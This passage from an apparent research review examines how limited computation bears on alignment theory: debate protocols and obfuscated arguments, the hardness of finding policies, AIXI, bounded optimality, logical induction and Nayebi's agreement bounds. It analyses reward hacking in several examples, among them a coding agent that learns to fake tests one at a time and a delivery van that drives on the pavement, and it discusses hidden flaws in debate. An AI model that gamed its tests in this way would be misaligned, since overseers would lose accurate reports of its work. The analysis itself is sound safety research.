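For ρ = 4, d = 5 and a 10% chance of error, it needs at least 820 answers.

Suppose a checker looks up 100 answers. Li and colleagues show that there is always some set of answers that would reverse the main conclusion if changed, and that the checker has at most a 100/1,024 chance (about 10%) of looking at that set. After such a change, the checker would usually see no difference and reach the same verdict.

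This bound is compatible with the constant number of human questions in doubly-efficient debate, because Bob predicts most of the human answers and the bound counts his predictions as well as the judge's questions. For the 99-paper argument with five levels, doubly-efficient debate could ask a person a single question, but the debaters would have to work through about 9.5 billion statements.

The bound doesn't apply to a protocol that uses more information about human judgement than the answers it gives to questions. Single-prover interactive proofs do this with mathematical formulas, but Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could read human judgement like a program. They also suggest exploiting Alice's computation being limited too. Bob's random choices make no use of his ability to solve the same problems as Alice, and a protocol that used this ability might do better.

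### Whether enough questions have stable arguments

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* adopted prover-estimator debate and its stability assumption before the protocol's designers published it. The scope of such a safety case depends on how many important questions have stable arguments.

In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), the post that announced the protocol, Beth Barnes admired the technical work but didn't think it should change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She and Christiano had described the difficulty as telling a flawed argument from an honest one that looks the same. Anyone who rejects every argument that might be obfuscated will avoid being fooled, but will also reject the honest ones. She didn't think the protocol solved the examples from their experiments.

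Another researcher replied that the result should still surprise most people who knew about the problem, because it shows that obfuscation threatens the protocol's usefulness but not its safety. Barnes had already taken that for granted. They disagreed partly about what counts as solving the problem. A developer who mainly fears that training will reward false answers gets a guarantee against this if a good Bob can be found, but one who needs true answers to be approved gets a guarantee only where stable arguments exist.

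Barnes also objected that the definition of stability in the 2025 version excluded any argument in which errors accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct. The corrected definition lets errors grow by a factor of ρ at each level. It therefore allows such a proof if ρ is at least the number of sub-claims, but the protocol then saves nothing over a full search.

Some tasks that motivate this research have the same structure. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* uses the example of an AI system that drafts contracts and laws, and notes that misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions. If a contract has 500 clauses and any bad one would make it unsafe to sign, the obvious argument that it is safe has a sensitivity of 500. A useful stable argument would need overlapping evidence, in the way that several software tests may cover the same piece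 of code.

In their announcement, Brown-Cohen and Irving said they had proved that stable arguments exist whenever enough independent pieces of evidence support the truth. This result also predates the corrected definition. They acknowledged that the result doesn't settle whether most questions have such evidence, and that people would need some way to tell whether the evidence is independent. Irving added that stability is not enough, because Alice must also know the answers to her sub-claims. Otherwise she could rewrite a problem mathematically so that it appeared to have a lot of independent evidence, none of which she could evaluate.

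Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that important questions will divide into two kinds. Debaters could settle mathematical questions, where the answer depends on every step, with proofs that a computer can check. For questions that depend on many uncertain pieces of evidence, they could use stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also argue that people should distrust any argument that combines many fuzzy judgements but fails if one of them is slightly off. This is a good reason to reject some arguments, but the honest physics arguments in the experiments reached correct conclusions even though they were long and depended on many steps.

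Other commenters questioned what the protocol assumes about the debaters and the judge. One asked whether Alice could hide a flaw using a rule of thumb that Bob lacked. Irving answered that the theorem assumes both debaters have the same abilities, as when they are copies of one model, and that he would expect the protocol to fail if Alice were much stronger. Another asked what would happen if people systematically misjudged certain claims, such as by rating anything unpleasant as improbable. Irving replied that debate is a faster way to reach the verdict that people would reach by examining every branch, so a bias in human judgement can make that verdict wrong even without debate.

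Barnes places her hope in arguments that are long and unstable but whose flaws debaters can find quickly because they understand the subject. A mathematician, for example, may see at once that a proposed lemma is false. She and Irving agreed that the next step was to find out how often obfuscated arguments arise in practice. Irving thought most experiments since 2020 had been too small or too shallow to detect them, and wanted new question sets designed to provoke them. Barnes wanted well-trained judges to study each case closely, and researchers to measure whether debate gives the right answer very reliably, not just whether it beats a baseline.

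## Hardness results for finding good policies

Even the debate protocols designed for players with limited computation assume that training will find good strategies. The computation needed to find a good policy depends more on what the agent can observe and how the problem is described than on the number of policies.

### Problems with every state on a list

Suppose the cleaning robot always knows which of its ten rooms are clean, so it is in one of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. In each state it can try to clean any of the ten rooms, and each attempt succeeds with a known probability. There are 10¹⁰²⁴ policies that assign one room to each state, but dynamic programming can find an optimal policy without trying them all. It starts at the last step, works out the best action in every state, and records each state's value. It then uses those values to choose the best actions one step earlier, and continues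 back to the first step. For ten steps, this takes at most 10 × 1,024 × 10 × 1,024 small calculations, or about 105 million, which a laptop can do in about a second.

The robot's problem is a Markov decision process, the kind of model Turner and colleagues used for their theorems on power-seeking. Polynomial-time methods for such problems already existed when Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, proved them P-complete. This makes them among the hardest problems in P, so dividing the work among many processors probably cannot make it dramatically faster. If the result of every action is certain, parallel computers can solve the problem very quickly.

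The tractability assumption is therefore close to true for an agent that knows its environment and has few states to consider. The agent in Turner and colleagues' two-door example could find its optimal policy almost instantly.

However, "polynomial" here means polynomial in the length of the list of states. A house with 100 rooms, each in one of two conditions, has 2¹⁰⁰ states, too many for any computer to list. *The Complexity of Plan Existence and Evaluation in Probabilistic Domains* distinguishes such "flat" lists from "succinct" descriptions, which represent a state as a setting of yes-or-no variables. A succinct description of a hundred variables and the rules for changing them might fit on a page. A method whose running time is proportional to the length of the list then takes time exponential in the length of the description. *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems*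 (Littman, Dean and Kaelbling, 1995) similarly describes these problems as efficiently solvable in theory but calls for practical algorithms for large ones.

Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues (2000), in *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems*, report that for some very succinct descriptions of a decision process, no polynomial-time algorithm can compute the optimal policy. This result doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture such as P ≠ NP. But having many states doesn't make every problem hard. For example, a robot whose goal is to maximise a count of rooms can still do so one room at a time.

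### Hidden state

A real robot may not know which rooms are clean, so it has to choose each action based on what it has observed so far. If each step brings one of two sensor readings, a robot that acts for 50 steps could face 2⁵⁰ − 1 histories, and the best action may differ between them. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that planning with hidden state over a finite number of steps is PSPACE-complete, even when the states are listed explicitly. If the robot observes nothing and so has to fix its plan in advance, the problem is NP-complete.

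They also showed that there is probably no efficient way to run an optimal policy for hidden-state problems, even after unlimited computation beforehand. The tractability assumption covers only the search for a policy, so it doesn't remove this difficulty. A theorem about the optimal agent in such an environment may describe an agent that no computer could run fast enough, even if its developers could find the optimal policy.

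A theorist can avoid this by considering only policies that are small enough to store. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that finding the best of these is complete for a class between NP and PSPACE. Part of the difficulty is computing a policy's exact expected reward, which is an average over a vast number of possible histories. Estimating it takes much less work. If each run's total reward lies between 0 and 1, averaging 10,000 simulated runs gives a typical error of at most 0.005.

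| What the agent faces, with all states on a list | Difficulty of finding an optimal policy |
|---|---|
| It sees the state at every step. | P-complete |
| It sees nothing and acts for a fixed number of steps. | NP-complete |
| It sees only part of the state, acts for a fixed number of steps and must use a small policy. | Complete for a class between NP and PSPACE |
| It sees only part of the state and acts for a fixed number of steps. | PSPACE-complete |
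| Several agents share a goal but see different things, and act for fewer steps than there are states. | NEXP-complete |
| It sees only part of the state and acts forever. | Undecidable |

A problem is undecidable if no program can answer it correctly in every case, however long it runs. *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* credits Madani and colleagues with proving in 1999 that it is undecidable whether any policy reaches a given expected reward. So even a theorist who grants an agent unlimited computing power can't always assume that it can find an exact optimum. But if later rewards count for less, a planner can get arbitrarily close to the optimum by ignoring everything beyond some distant step.

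### The combination lock

An agent without a description of its environment must also learn by trial and error. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) illustrates the difficulty of this using a "combination lock", a chain of states with two actions at each step. The right action leads to the next state and the wrong one ends the attempt. The only reward comes at the end of the chain.

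A lock with 50 steps has 2⁵⁰ possible sequences, about 1.1 × 10¹⁵, and one of them is correct. A simulated agent that made a million attempts a second would need about 36 years to try them all. A physical robot that took a minute per attempt would need about 2 billion years.

Learning from failed attempts may not help. Q-learning, a standard method, keeps an estimate of how much reward each action in each state will bring. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018), which traces the lock example back to work by Koenig and Simmons, points out that if these estimates start at zero, they stay there until the agent happens to perform the whole correct sequence, no matter how many times it fails first.

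Now suppose the lock clicks after each correct action. The agent tries one action at the first step and, if it hears no click, tries the other on its next attempt. It then repeats the action that worked and tests the second step in the same way. Each step takes at most two trials, so the agent opens the lock in at most 100.

A designer can also provide hints by ordering tasks from easy to hard. *TorsionNet* (2020), a paper about searching for the shapes molecules can take, analyses a series of locks in which the first needs one correct action, the second needs two, and so on. For T steps and A actions, an agent that explores at random but works through the locks in order needs about A × T³ attempts, ignoring constants and logarithms, or 250,000 for the 50-step lock with two actions.

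An agent that can see how far it got may not need any deliberate hints. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) considers a similar task with N steps, in which the fastest possible learner remembers which actions were right and needs (N + 1)/2 attempts on average.

| Method | Information it uses | Work needed for 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | The final reward | About 1.1 × 10¹⁵ attempts on average |
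| Random exploration of longer and longer locks | A reward for completing each lock | Roughly 250,000 attempts |
| Testing one step at a time | A click after each correct action | At most 100 attempts |
| Fastest possible learner | Its position in the chain | 25.5 attempts on average |
| Dynamic programming | A full description of the lock | About 100 calculations and no failed attempts |

The 2⁵⁰ figure therefore applies to blind search, and most of the difficulty disappears once the agent gets any information during the search. A flawed reward can accidentally supply that information by giving partial credit. For example, a coding agent scored on the share of 50 tests its program passes can learn to fake the tests one at a time.

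Researchers still use such locks to test exploration methods. In *ReversedQ* (2026), the agent's first action commits it to one of two locks, with rewards of 0.25 and 1. An agent can learn to open the lock with the smaller reward and never discover the better one, so an agent that misses the optimum may still have found some reward.

### When a few features predict every reward

Real environments have too many states to list, so reinforcement learning often relies on features, which are numbers that summarise a state and an action. Ideally, a weighted sum of the features predicts how much reward an agent will earn if it takes that action and then follows a given policy. If such predictions are possible for every policy, and the learner can use a simulator to see what happens after any action in any state, polynomial-time learning methods exist. Researchers have proved hardness results for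 cases where such predictions are possible only for the optimal policy.

Karimi and Tan (2025), in *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial $q^{\pi}$-Realizability*, studied the middle case, where the prediction is exact for every policy in a chosen set. The learner has to find a policy whose expected reward is within ε of the best in that set. They proved that this is NP-hard under the following conditions:

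- the set contains "greedy" policies, which give each action a score by a second weighted sum and take the highest-scoring action;
- ε is at most 0.05, on tasks whose total reward lies between 0 and 1;
- with d features, the number of steps grows as the cube root of d, and the number of states grows exponentially in that cube root.

The result holds even though the agent sees the state and can query the simulator freely. For policies that choose actions at random, with higher-scoring actions more likely, Karimi and Tan proved that the time needed grows almost exponentially in the cube root of d. Their proof relies on a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP, that even randomized algorithms need exponential time to solve a standard kind of logic puzzle.

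The NP-hardness proof takes a puzzle, in which yes-or-no variables must be set to meet a list of conditions, and turns it into a task for an agent. One example has three variables and two conditions. The first condition is met if x₁ is true, x₂ is false or x₃ is true, and the second is met if x₁ is false, x₂ is true or x₃ is false. The agent sets the variables one by one, and its only reward is the fraction of conditions met at the end. Six of the eight possible settings meet both conditions and earn 1, while the other two earn 1/2. With 50 variables, the same construction has about 2.3 × 10¹⁵ states but only about 162,000 features. An efficient method for finding near-optimal policies would solve puzzles that are NP-hard to solve even approximately.

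An agent that tossed a coin for each variable in the small example would earn 7/8 on average. The same is true of any puzzle whose conditions each involve three different variables, because each condition fails for only one of the eight settings of its variables. So search in this family is hard only for scores above 7/8. If a score of 0.8 were enough for a policy to do damage, an agent could find such a policy by tossing coins.

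### Policies that need time to run

A limit on computation can also apply to the policy itself. *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning* (Ghugare, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) limits the number of steps a policy may take to choose an action, and does not count the computation needed to find the policy. If n is the length of the state in bits, one group of policies might get n² steps per decision and another a fixed multiple of n³.

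The policy hierarchy theorem applies to any two time limits g(n) and t(n) for which g(n) becomes negligible compared with t(n)/log t(n) as n grows. For each such pair, there is a task whose optimal policy needs time of order t(n), and on which every policy limited to time g(n) does arbitrarily worse. The theorem also requires a fixed maximum length for the policies' programs.

The proof uses a task with a single decision. The state contains the text of a program, followed by padding, and the right answer is the opposite of the program's answer when given this state. A policy with enough time can run the program and give the opposite answer, but a fast policy is wrong whenever the state contains its own text.

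These failures can be extremely rare. The task draws the program at random, so if programs could have up to 100 bits, it would draw a given policy's own text about once in 2.5 × 10³⁰ episodes. The proof makes the average loss large by setting the penalty for a wrong answer as high as necessary. It shows that some tasks require more computation per decision, but not that ordinary tasks or dangerous ones do.

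In a second theorem, a fast policy matches the optimal one on every training task but fails on infinitely many longer tasks. There are finitely many training tasks, so the fast policy can memorise the answers. A developer who saw only the training scores couldn't tell the two policies apart.

Ghugare and colleagues also trained networks that apply the same block of computation repeatedly before choosing an action. On a version of the puzzle Lights Out, where pressing a switch also flips its neighbours, a network with ten repetitions solved 72% of the training tasks. A conventional deep network solved 0.3%, although it used about twice as much computation and five times as many parameters. The form of the extra computation evidently has to suit the task.

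In a further experiment with a box-moving task, a network with five repetitions learned from data that a network with one repetition had collected, and did much better than that network. The weaker network had already encountered nearly everything it needed to learn the task, and was limited mainly by how little it could compute at each decision.

### Why hardness is weak evidence of safety

NP-hardness doesn't guarantee that an AI system will fail to find a harmful policy, because the cases that arise in practice may be easy, as they can be for subset sum. Karimi and Tan describe their results as worst-case and hope that researchers will find extra assumptions under which learning is efficient.

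Arora (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, makes an assumption of this sort for games with hidden state. Any difference between two possible models of the world must show up clearly in a short run of observations. This excludes games in which an agent would need exponentially many observations to learn the rules. Under this assumption, Arora's method gradually approaches the performance of the best fixed policy. The guarantee counts the games played but not the computation needed to choose the most promising policy for each stretch of play, so it also relies on the assumption that this choice is tractable.

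Finding a policy that is only approximately optimal can still be hard. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* shows that, for several kinds of hidden-state problem, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best possible score, even one per cent, unless some complexity classes believed to be different are equal. An algorithm without such a guarantee may still do well in most cases.

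A policy can also cause harm without being near-optimal. Suppose a company scores its self-driving vans on how quickly they make 50 deliveries. Finding the fastest order of stops is NP-hard in general, and the vans may never find it. But a van that takes a mediocre route and drives along the pavement could beat every van that stays on the road, and training might lead to this behaviour after a few small deviations. The policy that the company wants is the hard one to find, as in the earlier example, where the flawed policy was easy to find.

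Hardness can be a bigger obstacle for the overseer than for the robot. Suppose the homeowner wants to know whether any policy would flood the house with probability above 0.001. If a flood counts as a reward of 1 and everything else as 0, this is the same as asking whether any policy has an expected reward above 0.001. With hidden state, questions of this form are PSPACE-complete. The robot needs only one such policy, which it might find by luck or with a hint, but the owner has to rule out every policy to be sure that none exists.

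The owner does have the advantage of choosing the problem. If they confine the robot to ten rooms whose condition it can always see, and know how likely each action is to succeed, dynamic programming will take about a second to compute the highest possible probability of a flood.

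## Theories of agents that pay for their computation

Several theories build limits on computation into the definition of a good agent. They are attempts to explain how a sensible agent should behave when it can't find an optimal policy, a question that remains open even after a proof that such a policy is hard to find. The usual point of comparison is an agent with unlimited computation.

### AIXI

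Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000). AIXI starts out knowing nothing about its environment and predicts it by Solomonoff induction, which favours shorter programs. It then follows the policy with the highest weighted reward:

π* = argmax Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) × V(π, q), over all policies π.

The sum runs over all programs q that fit the observations so far. The length of q in bits is ℓ(q), and V(π, q) is the total reward π would earn up to some final step if q were the environment. A program ten bits shorter than another gets 1,024 times the weight.

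No computer can run AIXI, however much time it has, whereas a search through 2¹⁰⁰ policies would eventually end. AIXI has to consider infinitely many programs, and some of them run forever without producing the next observation. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can always tell which programs never finish.

A computer could in principle run AIXItl, Hutter's time-limited version of AIXI. AIXItl considers only programs at most l bits long that take at most t steps per decision. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will earn. Because a program could be chosen for an inflated estimate, AIXItl accepts only programs for which it has found a proof, at most l_P bits long, that their estimates are never too high. It then takes the action of the accepted program with the highest estimate.

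According to *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, the initial search for proofs of up to l_P bits takes time of order l_P² × 2^(l_P). Each decision takes time of order 2^l × t, where l is the maximum program length in bits and t is the time allowed per program. If l is 100, enough for about twelve letters of text, and t is a millisecond, one decision takes about 4 × 10¹⁹ years. If l_P is 1,000, the initial search takes about 10³⁰⁷ steps.

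The factor 2^l counts as a constant because it doesn't depend on t. Hutter would have preferred a program that stays within the limit t and is at least as intelligent as every other program with that limit, but *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* says that such a program might not exist.

Nearly all of AIXItl's computation is search, since the winning program itself takes at most t steps. Christiano's Opt could look for the program and its proof together, as a single string. With programs of 100 bits and proofs of 1,000 bits, each decision would take 1,100 evaluations. The difference between AIXItl and a practical agent is therefore mostly the tractability assumption.

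### The best program for a given machine

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) argues that perfect rationality is the wrong target for AI because it requires an agent to take the best action without any delay for thinking. Researchers had often settled for programs that eventually work out what the best action would have been. A chess program of this kind chooses the right move but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. An agent could instead decide how much thought to give each move, but deciding this well also takes thought, often more than choosing the move does.

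Russell and Subramanian's alternative is bounded optimality, which asks for the best program instead of the best action. For a machine M and a range of environments E, the bounded-optimal program is

p* = argmax V(p, M, E), over all programs p that M can run,

where V is the average utility of everything that happens when M runs p. Delays count against a program automatically, because a chess program that thinks for too long loses on time. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2^67,108,864 different programs. At least one of them must have the best average result against a given population of grandmasters, so the standard is one that a real machine can meet.

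The best program depends on the machine that runs it. One of Russell and Subramanian's examples is a mail sorter that must choose a bin for each letter before the next one arrives. Suppose it has three procedures for reading addresses, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and earn 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 points on average if they finish in time. The next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment within 10 seconds. The slowest procedure finishes in time for 30% of letters and averages 0.21 points per letter. The middle procedure finishes in time for half of them and averages 0.25, and no sequence of procedures does better. On a machine twice as fast, the slowest procedure would average 0.455 and the middle one only 0.375.

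Limited computation can also reverse a conclusion about ideal agents. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. If two perfect reasoners know how many rounds they will play, they betray each other in every round. They are sure to betray in the last round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Neyman that simple machines can cooperate almost completely if their number of internal states is less than exponential in the number of rounds. For example, a machine with fewer states than there are rounds can't count the rounds, so it can't wait until the last one to betray.

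Bounded optimality limits the agent's computation but not the computation needed to find the agent's program, so it moves the tractability assumption from the agent to its designer. Russell and Subramanian acknowledge that they don't yet know the best chess program for an eight-megabyte computer. They prove their results for machines like the mail sorter, whose design only requires arranging a fixed list of procedures.

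Russell and Subramanian also define a weaker standard than bounded optimality, called asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets it if, on a machine faster by some constant factor, it does as well as the best program does on the original machine. Christiano's competitiveness standard similarly allows a constant factor, but such factors can be very large. In AIXItl, for example, the constant can be 2¹⁰⁰.

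Russell and Subramanian suspect that designs meant for unlimited time are poor starting points for bounded-optimal ones. Hobson, in defending unbounded analysis, expected them to be good starting points. Chess is evidence for Hobson's view, while the mail sorter is some evidence for Russell and Subramanian's, because its best program depends on deadlines that an unbounded analysis would leave out.

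### Paying to examine plans

A simple example shows how an agent approaches the unbounded ideal as computation gets cheaper. Suppose a robot can examine candidate plans one at a time. Each plan's value is a random number between 0 and 1, and examining a plan costs c on the same scale. The best of k plans is worth k/(k + 1) on average, so the robot's net score is

k/(k + 1) − ck.

After the robot has examined k plans, examining one more raises the average value of the best by 1/((k + 1)(k + 2)). The robot should stop when this gain falls below c, the penalty for examining a plan. The best k is about 1/√c − 1, which gives a net score of about (1 − √c)². If c falls to a hundredth of its original value, the shortfall from the ideal score of 1 falls to about a tenth of its original value.

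Now suppose that one plan in 10,000 has a flaw that makes it look perfect. The robot doesn't know this, so it chooses a flawed plan whenever it examines one.

| Cost of examining a plan | Plans examined | Average net score, ignoring flaws | Chance of choosing a flawed plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9 | 0.81 | 0.09% |
| 0.0001 | 99 | 0.98 | 1% |
| 0.000001 | 999 | 0.998 | 9.5% |
| 0.00000001 | 9,999 | 0.9998 | 63% |
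| Free | All of them | 1 | 100% |

At a search cost of 0.0001, a theorist who assumes search is free predicts the robot's score to within 2%, but also predicts that the robot will certainly choose a flawed plan, when the actual chance is only 1%. As the cost falls further, the score barely changes, but the chance of choosing a flawed plan rises steeply. An agent can therefore score almost as well as the ideal agent by its own measure and still behave very differently.

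The robot's choice of k agrees with a theorem by Russell and Subramanian. If each unit of time carries a fixed penalty and the machine runs its procedures in a fixed order, the best program is the single procedure with the highest quality minus time penalty. Here the procedures are "examine one plan", "examine two plans" and so on.

A robot that can react to what it finds does better. The economist Herbert Simon proposed stopping at the first option that meets a preset standard. With c = 0.01, the best standard is about 0.86. The robot then examines about seven plans on average and nets about 0.86 points instead of 0.81. Even in this small example, "the best that the robot can do" depends on which programs its designer considers.

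Reducing the penalty for computation doesn't always improve an agent gradually. Suppose the robot could earn one point by finding its counter's maintenance code, which has 60 binary digits. It would need about 5.8 × 10¹⁷ tries on average, so searching is worthwhile only if the penalty per try is below about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ points. If the penalty fell from 0.01 to 10⁻¹⁵ points, the robot would still ignore the code, but after another thousandfold drop it would search until it found the code. Theorems about optimal agents are a good guide to the scores of bounded agents when good plans are common, but not when one plan scores far above the rest.

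### Beliefs about unfinished calculations

An agent that pays for computation will be unsure about facts it could work out in principle, such as whether a large number is prime. Ordinary probability theory rules out this kind of doubt, because it requires an agent that is certain of some axioms to be certain of everything that follows from them.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) proposed a standard for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, treating the probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement eventually pays one dollar if the statement is provable and nothing if it is refutable, so a price of 60 cents means a probability of 60%. A logical inductor sets new prices each day so that no trader who calculates in polynomial time can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum.

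Suppose the market prices every statement in an endless list at 60 cents, and each is proved a month after it is priced. A trader who spots the pattern can make 40 cents per share forever, with only a month's purchases at risk. A logical inductor must therefore learn to price these statements close to a dollar before the proofs arrive. If no fast method can predict distant digits of π, the inductor must learn to price "this digit is 7" at about ten cents.

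Garrabrant and colleagues describe a program that meets this standard. It simulates a growing collection of traders and uses brute force to find prices that they can't exploit, which makes it far too slow for practical use. The guarantee also concerns the long run, so traders may win a great deal before the prices settle. The limit on computation applies to the traders, and the inductor uses much more computation than they do. Logical induction therefore gives a bounded agent a standard for its beliefs but no practical way to meet it, and it doesn't specify which calculations are worth doing.

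### Guarantees for efficient learners

In her learning-theoretic agenda, Vanessa Kosoy looks for guarantees that efficient algorithms can meet. Learning theorists often try to limit an agent's regret, which is the reward it loses by not following the best policy from the start. Low regret isn't enough for Kosoy's purpose, because an agent that learns from few observations may still need exponential time to choose each action.

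Kosoy's undated funding proposal, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, describes her group's current work. One aim is to explain how learners exploit the way the world divides into parts, which could exponentially reduce both the data and the computation they need. For instance, if each of ten rooms in a house can have one of four layouts, the house has about a million possible layouts, but a learner that treats the rooms separately has to consider only 40 room layouts.

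Kosoy also wants a theory of agents that reason about their own thinking. She hopes it will explain uncertainty about mathematics, as logical induction is meant to, and how agents should handle traps, her term for dangerous events that nobody can reverse. Extra computation may not solve the problem of traps. If one of two unmarked switches floods the house and nothing else distinguishes them, a robot with unlimited computation still has a 50% chance of choosing the wrong one, so it needs a label or someone to ask.

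Another part of the agenda concerns environments that contain other agents. Standard learning theory usually assumes that one of the learner's hypotheses is exactly true, but a learner can't hold a complete model of an agent as complicated as itself. AIXI has this problem too, because it considers only environments that a program can simulate, and no program can simulate another AIXI. Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism lets a hypothesis describe some features of the environment and leave the rest open. The agent prepares for the worst case among the remaining possibilities. Kosoy announced two further papers in 2025, *Infra-Bayesian Decision-Estimation Theory* and *Ambiguous Online Learning*.

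Kosoy hopes that the finished theory will let researchers prove that an alignment method works under clearly stated assumptions, but doesn't claim in the proposal to have such a proof for any practical system. If the research programme succeeds, its theorems won't need a separate assumption that somebody can find the policy they describe.

### Nayebi's agreement game

In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025), Aran Nayebi studies how much people and AI systems would have to communicate to agree on what people want. The model is a game with N agents, some human and some artificial, and M objectives. Each objective gives each of D possible states of the world a score between 0 and 1. Agents have their own starting probabilities and private knowledge, and they take turns announcing the score they expect. They agree when, for every objective, any two agents' expected scores differ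 by at most ε, with probability greater than 1 − δ.

For example, suppose the owner of a house knows whether the attic door is open, and the robot knows whether its battery is full. The score is 1 if both are true and 0 otherwise, and each side thinks there is a 50% chance that the fact it doesn't know is true. If both facts are true, the owner announces an expected score of 0.5. The robot infers that the door is open, because the owner would otherwise have announced 0, so it announces 1. The owner then infers that the battery is full, and they agree.

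Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that perfect reasoners with the same starting probabilities can't knowingly disagree. Scott Aaronson later showed that two of them need only about 1/(δε²) messages to reach approximate agreement, regardless of the number of states. Nayebi drops the assumption that they start with the same probabilities. With unlimited computation, two agents and one objective, his procedure needs at most about D + 1/(ε²δ²) messages, where D is the number of states. The bound depends on D because each surprising message rules out some possibilities for at least one agent, and it may take about D such messages before the agents' beliefs fit a single set of starting probabilities.

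Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, puts more weight on lower bounds, which hold even for agents with unlimited computation. The most general says that for some objectives and starting probabilities, any procedure needs a number of bits of order

M × N² × log(1/ε).

The proof gives each agent a random whole number that only it knows and bases the score on the sum of these numbers. Two agents must exchange at least log₂((1 − δ)/(2ε)) bits, which means six bits for ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. The agents have the same starting probabilities and the same objective, so they differ only in their private numbers.

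Unlimited search can't replace these bits. With Opt, the robot could search through every number the owner might have, but it would have nothing to score them against. Marklund and colleagues' bound on the information in a safe proxy is a similar limit. Such obstacles exist even when the tractability assumption is true, so they don't come from removing it.

However, the bound is small for most numbers of objectives. At six bits each, a person could settle a million separate objectives with an AI system in 750 kilobytes. Communication becomes impossible only if the number of objectives is exponential, as when each of 2¹⁰⁰ states needs its own objective. The proof uses unrelated objectives, so settling one doesn't help settle the next. Human preferences are usually more regular. For example, someone who dislikes a flooded kitchen will probably also dislike a flooded bathroom.

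The factor N² is also doubtful. The proof in the 2025 version shows that each pair of agents needs some bits and then adds these up over all pairs, but one message can serve many pairs. If a thousand agents each sent a rounded number to a coordinator, who sent back the total, they would need about 34,000 bits, while six bits for each of the 499,500 pairs would come to about 3 million. This gap widens as the number of agents grows, so the argument seems to support a factor of N instead.

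Nayebi obtains a much larger bound, of order M × N² × (Dν + log(1/ε)), for agents that change their minds only gradually and reconcile their starting probabilities before they agree on the scores. Here ν is the distance between those probabilities and is at most 1. For the house with a hundred rooms, D is 2¹⁰⁰, so even a distance of 0.1 leads to more than 10²⁹ bits. But much of this communication comes from the procedure, which makes the owner and the robot agree about the probability of every possible state of the house. An owner who cares only about the attic doesn't need that much agreement.

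### What limited computation adds

Nayebi's bounded agents can compute the score of a given state and draw random samples from one another's priors. They estimate everything else by sampling. His upper bound on their running time includes a term of order B^(N²D), where B is at least 80 when ε is 0.5. With two agents and ten states, B^(N²D) is at least 80⁴⁰, or about 10⁷⁶.

The numbers get even larger if the agents also have to be hard to distinguish from perfect reasoners. In Nayebi's example, two agents who share their starting probabilities and have loose standards for agreement may need a number of operations with about 19 trillion digits. In the 2025 version of the example, the number had about 26 billion digits. Both are upper limits on the time one procedure needs, so they don't show that agreement is this difficult. The large change between versions suggests that the figures depend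 mostly on details of the proof.

A further result gives a lower bound on the number of samples that sampling-based procedures need. If two agents' starting probabilities differ only over a rare state, they need roughly enough samples to encounter that state, or about a million if its probability is one in a million. Nayebi constructs a case in which the rare state's probability shrinks exponentially with the number of states. With 50 states, the agents need about 5 × 10²¹ samples.

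Nayebi concludes that reward hacking is "globally inevitable" in large task spaces, because finite samples will miss rare states where the loss is high. He uses the bound that grows with D to extend the claim to unbounded agents that update gradually. He advises concentrating oversight on the situations where mistakes would be most serious instead of trying to cover every situation equally.

The theorem supports the advice better than it supports the claim of inevitability. A state with a probability of 10⁻²¹ hardly affects an expected score between 0 and 1, so two agents could agree to within 0.01 even if one had never considered it. The state becomes dangerous if a system steers towards it, but the agents in the game only estimate scores. The argument that missed states lead to reward hacking therefore needs a further assumption, that training or the system's own search will find a policy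 that reaches them. If the system also relies on random sampling, it needs the same 5 × 10²¹ samples as its overseer. The overseer is at a disadvantage when the system has an easier route, such as a reward that gives partial credit along the way.

### How closely the game resembles training

Nayebi compares the game to training from human feedback. The human raters and AI systems are the agents, and their preferences, ratings and safety flags are the messages. A state is a prompt or a record of what the system did, including its tool use. His example objectives are helpfulness, harmlessness, honesty, refusal and privacy. For one person and one system, the general lower bound for five objectives is about 28 bits when ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, or fewer than four characters of text. The difficulty in this comparison must therefore come from the number of states.

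Training doesn't treat those states separately. A network that learns from ratings of some prompts applies what it has learned to similar ones, and whether it generalises correctly is a large part of the alignment problem. Nayebi's general bounds don't assume that states are similar in this way. He acknowledges that agreement can take much less computation when a problem has structure. If the conditions of a hundred rooms are independent, an agent that learns about some of them can draw a random state of the whole house with at most a hundred coin tosses, although there are 2¹⁰⁰ such states. He doubts that real problems divide into independent parts like this. He also suggests that systems trained largely on human writing may start with beliefs close to ours, which would make ν small.

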